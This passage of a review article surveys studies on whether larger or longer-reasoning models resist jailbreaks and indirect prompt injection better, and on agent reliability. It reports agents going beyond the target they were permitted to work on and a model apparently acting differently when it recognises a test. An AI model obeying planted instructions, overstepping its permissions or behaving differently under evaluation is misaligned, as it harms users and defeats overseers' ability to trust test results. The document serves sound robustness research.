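Two studies from 2026 question whether size helps, but neither tests many models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts included plain requests, role play and disguised text. The share of prompts that drew at least some harmful content ranged from 17.2% for Llama-3-8B to 62.0% for Mistral-7B.

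Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but the rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, meaning that larger models tended to be safer. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 12% of the time even if size had no effect, so the study is too small to settle the question. Its scores also depend heavily on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 18.4% when a language model judged the replies, but 40.8% when a cruder rule checked them for phrases of refusal. They have not yet validated either judge against human ratings, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

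The comparison by Tamber and colleagues better isolates the effect of size, because their three models come from one family and differ mainly in size. These are reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The first three attacks make small edits to a bad answer and succeed if it then outscores a good one. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

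| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as misspellings | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word swaps chosen using the model's internals | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the most robust on three of the four attacks, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none of the three had adversarial training, so the result agrees with what Howe and colleagues found for models without it. Three models are too few to show a trend, and robustness varied so much between Pythia training runs that the 3-billion-parameter model's advantage may be due to chance.

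A theoretical paper points the other way. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a model that reads N worked examples in its prompt and infers a rule from them. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance r. For a simplified, linear version of the transformer, they prove that

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁·r·√(d/m) + C₂·r²/√N + a small term

where d is the number of input dimensions, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m measures capacity as the width of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate one piece of the input to another. From this they derive that the largest shift the model can safely tolerate grows at least in proportion to √m, so quadrupling m doubles the shift that the guarantee covers.

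The guarantee applies to a toy model with one layer, and m is not the parameter count. The adversary shifts the whole distribution of tasks, whereas the attackers in the other studies search for the worst wording of one input.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. Within the Qwen2.5 family, tolerance for wrong labels rose as models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With four examples in the prompt, however, the 3-billion model tolerated 60% wrong labels and the 7-billion model 57%. Both figures exceed 50%, the largest share the paper describes testing, so the difference is unreliable. Across all 21 models, tolerance had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on clean prompts. Some of this apparent robustness may be ordinary ability, much as standard accuracy explained most of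 the accuracy under distribution shift in the ImageNet study.

### Letting the model reason for longer

Adversarial training has a limit that no amount of compute removes. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write its objective as

min_f E[ max_{t∈T} L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Adversarial training minimizes a model's average loss when an attacker makes the worst change to each input that leaves the correct answer the same. The attacker can only choose from changes the developer thought of, so any other change is a new attack that the model wasn't trained against.

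Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave two of the company's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more compute to reason before answering. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks in the study. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, an agent looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions. In many of these settings, the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased.

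More reasoning did not always make models more robust. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needs some compute to follow the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning also did not reliably help when the rule was vague, because it cannot settle what the rule leaves unclear. For example, a request for general information about plagiarism may or may not break a policy against helping people cheat, and attackers found requests that were similarly ambiguous.

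Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed in the models they tested.

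These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues instead checked whether the reasoning itself contained the attacker's content, the trend reversed. One 14-billion-parameter model went from about 90% robust against planted instructions at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Their explanation is simple probability. If each token has at least a small chance q of revealing something harmful, the chance that it happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

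1 − (1 − q)^L

With an invented q of one in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password gets it if the model writes it in visible reasoning, even if the final answer leaves it out. But if the attacker wants the model to follow a planted instruction, reasoning that mentions the instruction and then rejects it may do no harm. Wu and colleagues say the reversal need not mean an immediate practical risk. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and an attacker could trigger a harmful action before the final answer.

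Images were another exception in the OpenAI study. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attacked images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the longest reasoning shown. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, and that it helps more the closer the parts of that input are to the training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). It implies that adversarial training and longer reasoning work together, and that neither can replace the other.

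To test the idea, the researchers compared three similar vision-language models with little, moderate and extensive adversarial training. Each model had to describe a picture while an attacker altered the pixels to make the model produce a chosen sentence. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured how unlikely the model was to produce the attacker's sentence. A higher score meant the attack was harder. After 300 attack steps, the instruction had raised the most robust model's score from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference to the middle model (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack on the least robust model succeeded despite it.

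They found the same pattern with longer reasoning in InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model. Extra reasoning added little robustness to the original model, but considerably more after adversarial training of the part that processes images. For one attacked photograph of a weevil, the original model's reasoning described the insect as having no snout and led to the wrong animal, while the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times.

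## Frontier agents: whether more capable models resist attack and work reliably

Unlike the Pythia models that Howe and colleagues attacked, leading commercial models differ in training data, safety training and many other ways besides size, and their developers keep most of the details private. Comparing them can show whether capability and robustness are correlated, but not whether scaling caused either one.

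Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by reading email, browsing the web or running code. An attacker who can't talk to an agent directly can try an indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page so that the agent follows them instead of its user's.

### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Each scenario began with an agent partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and the participant wrote one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded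 only if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeeded, was 3.2% overall and ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, because the participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

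Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models had somewhat lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). A correlation at least that strong would turn up about 30% of the time if there were no link. But the comparison covered only 13 models, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.74 to 0.29, includes both a strong negative correlation and a weak positive one, so the result doesn't show that capability and robustness are unrelated.

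The researchers think that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The Claude and GPT-5 models all had low rates. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the training recipe, and models from the same developer have much else in common.

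Within the Claude family, the more capable models did better. The rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5 (the largest tier), 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest). Only Haiku had reasoning switched on, so size wasn't the only difference between the models.

Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for the models as people now use them. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people found a large share of the successful attacks. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

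To compare the models on the same attacks, the researchers took 2,679 that had already succeeded and reran them against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because some of the attacks were developed against the older one. But at most 369 were, and without them the older model's rate would still be about 36% or more.

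Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. The robust models therefore seem to resist most of the attacks that work on weaker ones, rather than just having different weaknesses.

There was also no dependable link between capability and robustness in an earlier Gray Swan competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models, including indirect injections and direct requests from a user. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5, which the researchers describe as about ten times as large as GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to attack. Longer reasoning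 helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all, a weaker effect than OpenAI found in its tests of inference-time compute.

### When a newer or larger model does worse

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family shows the opposite ordering from the Claude 4.5 family, though the gaps are small. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attack attempts succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable of the three variants, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

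Anthropic's later models show a similar exception. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allows up to 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5 but costs half as much, and *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, describes Fable's sister model Mythos as bigger than Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore probably not the largest model, though it had the lowest attack success rate.

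Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content from the model, rather than prompt injections by an outsider. Each model faced 15,652 attempts based on the same 7,826 harmful requests, and an attempt succeeded only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. The attack success rate rose from 2.72% for Fable 5 to 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. It was 5.76% for Opus 4.8.

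Fable 5 owed part of its lead to not answering. It replied to 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco therefore also calculated success rates among only the attempts that drew a reply:

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, revised in response to the model's replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

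The models were similarly vulnerable to adaptive attacks once they replied, but Fable 5.1 was much easier to persuade with a single rewording.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 months after Fable 5 and used a different language model to write the attacks, because a stronger one had become available. Franco therefore stands by the direction of the change but not its size. A stronger attacker might matter most when an attack rewords a request only once, since it can't try again. But a stronger attacker would not explain why adaptive attacks on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

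Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in its own tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

### Repeated attempts and outside safeguards

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 24 attempts would have brought the rate to 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

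Developers can also add safeguards around a model, such as filters that check what it reads or does. In Anthropic's browser tests, reported by VentureBeat, 50.7% of hijacking attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 without safeguards, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against the more capable Mythos Preview. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, making it harder to hijack than Mythos Preview without safeguards.

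It therefore matters whether a published figure is for a model alone or for a finished product. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off such protections during the competition, so their results are about the models. A company choosing an agent would find the figure with safeguards more useful, but an improvement in that figure doesn't show that the model itself has become more robust.

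### Doing the same job correctly every time

Agents can also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, each run five times.

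Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give only 0.04.

Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. Suppose one succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its consistency is 0.64, and if the runs are independent, its chance of completing a task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The other always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Its consistency is 1, and a company that knows which task it fails can safely use it for the other nine.

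Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents coped with changes. They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made software tools fail 20% of the time, then divided accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy. To measure predictability, they asked agents how confident they were after each task. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of all tasks could be well calibrated by giving 70% confidence every time, which wouldn't help users tell its successes from its failures. The researchers therefore also checked whether confidence was higher for successes. They counted agents as safer if they broke fewer rules and did less harm when they broke one.

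Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, despite much larger gains in accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but the ability to tell successes from failures did not improve on GAIA and sometimes got worse.

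Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

The way consistency is measured may explain part of the result. An agent that succeeds on a task 5% of the time scores 0.81, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a larger model sometimes solves a hard task that a smaller one almost always fails, it scores as less consistent, even though most users would prefer it. The researchers' overall score also depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, so an agent can lose points for reaching the right answer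 in a new way.

The evidence is also narrow because it includes only 26 customer-service tasks and one set of supporting software for each benchmark. Different software might change how consistently the same model works.

### Whether enough capability would make agents reliable

Two agents that fail equally often can differ in whether their failures are predictable, so Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, since it would be consistent and could state complete confidence and always be right. But they note that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep introducing harder ones.

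The objection partly holds even for agents that are not perfectly accurate. Raising the success rate on every task from 90% to 99% raises consistency from 0.64 to 0.96, and the chance of five correct runs in a row from 59% to 95%. An agent that already succeeds most of the time therefore becomes more consistent by becoming more accurate. The 15 models may have low consistency partly because they are at a middle stage, where they can solve many tasks only some of the time.

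But the accuracy a user needs depends on how often the agent does the job. An agent that is correct on 99% of runs has about a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. To have a 90% chance, it could fail only about once in 9,500 runs. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't distinguish an agent that reliable from one that fails ten times as often.

Whether a "sufficiently capable" agent is reliable also depends on what the phrase means. An agent that succeeds on every input, including reworded and attacked ones, is reliable by definition, but one with a perfect benchmark score may still fail on inputs the benchmark leaves out. This is a practical concern because, in the competition, models with nearly the same score on science questions differed considerably in how often attackers could hijack them.

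### Results from late 2026

Newer models do much better on some tests of reliability. In one, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

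The newest models still make mistakes on difficult expert work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2 on scientific tasks. Most participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was. The model may be less reliable for users who lack the expertise to notice such errors than it was for the specialists.

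Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal signals linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect. If models are more careful during tests, their scores will overstate how reliably they work in ordinary use.
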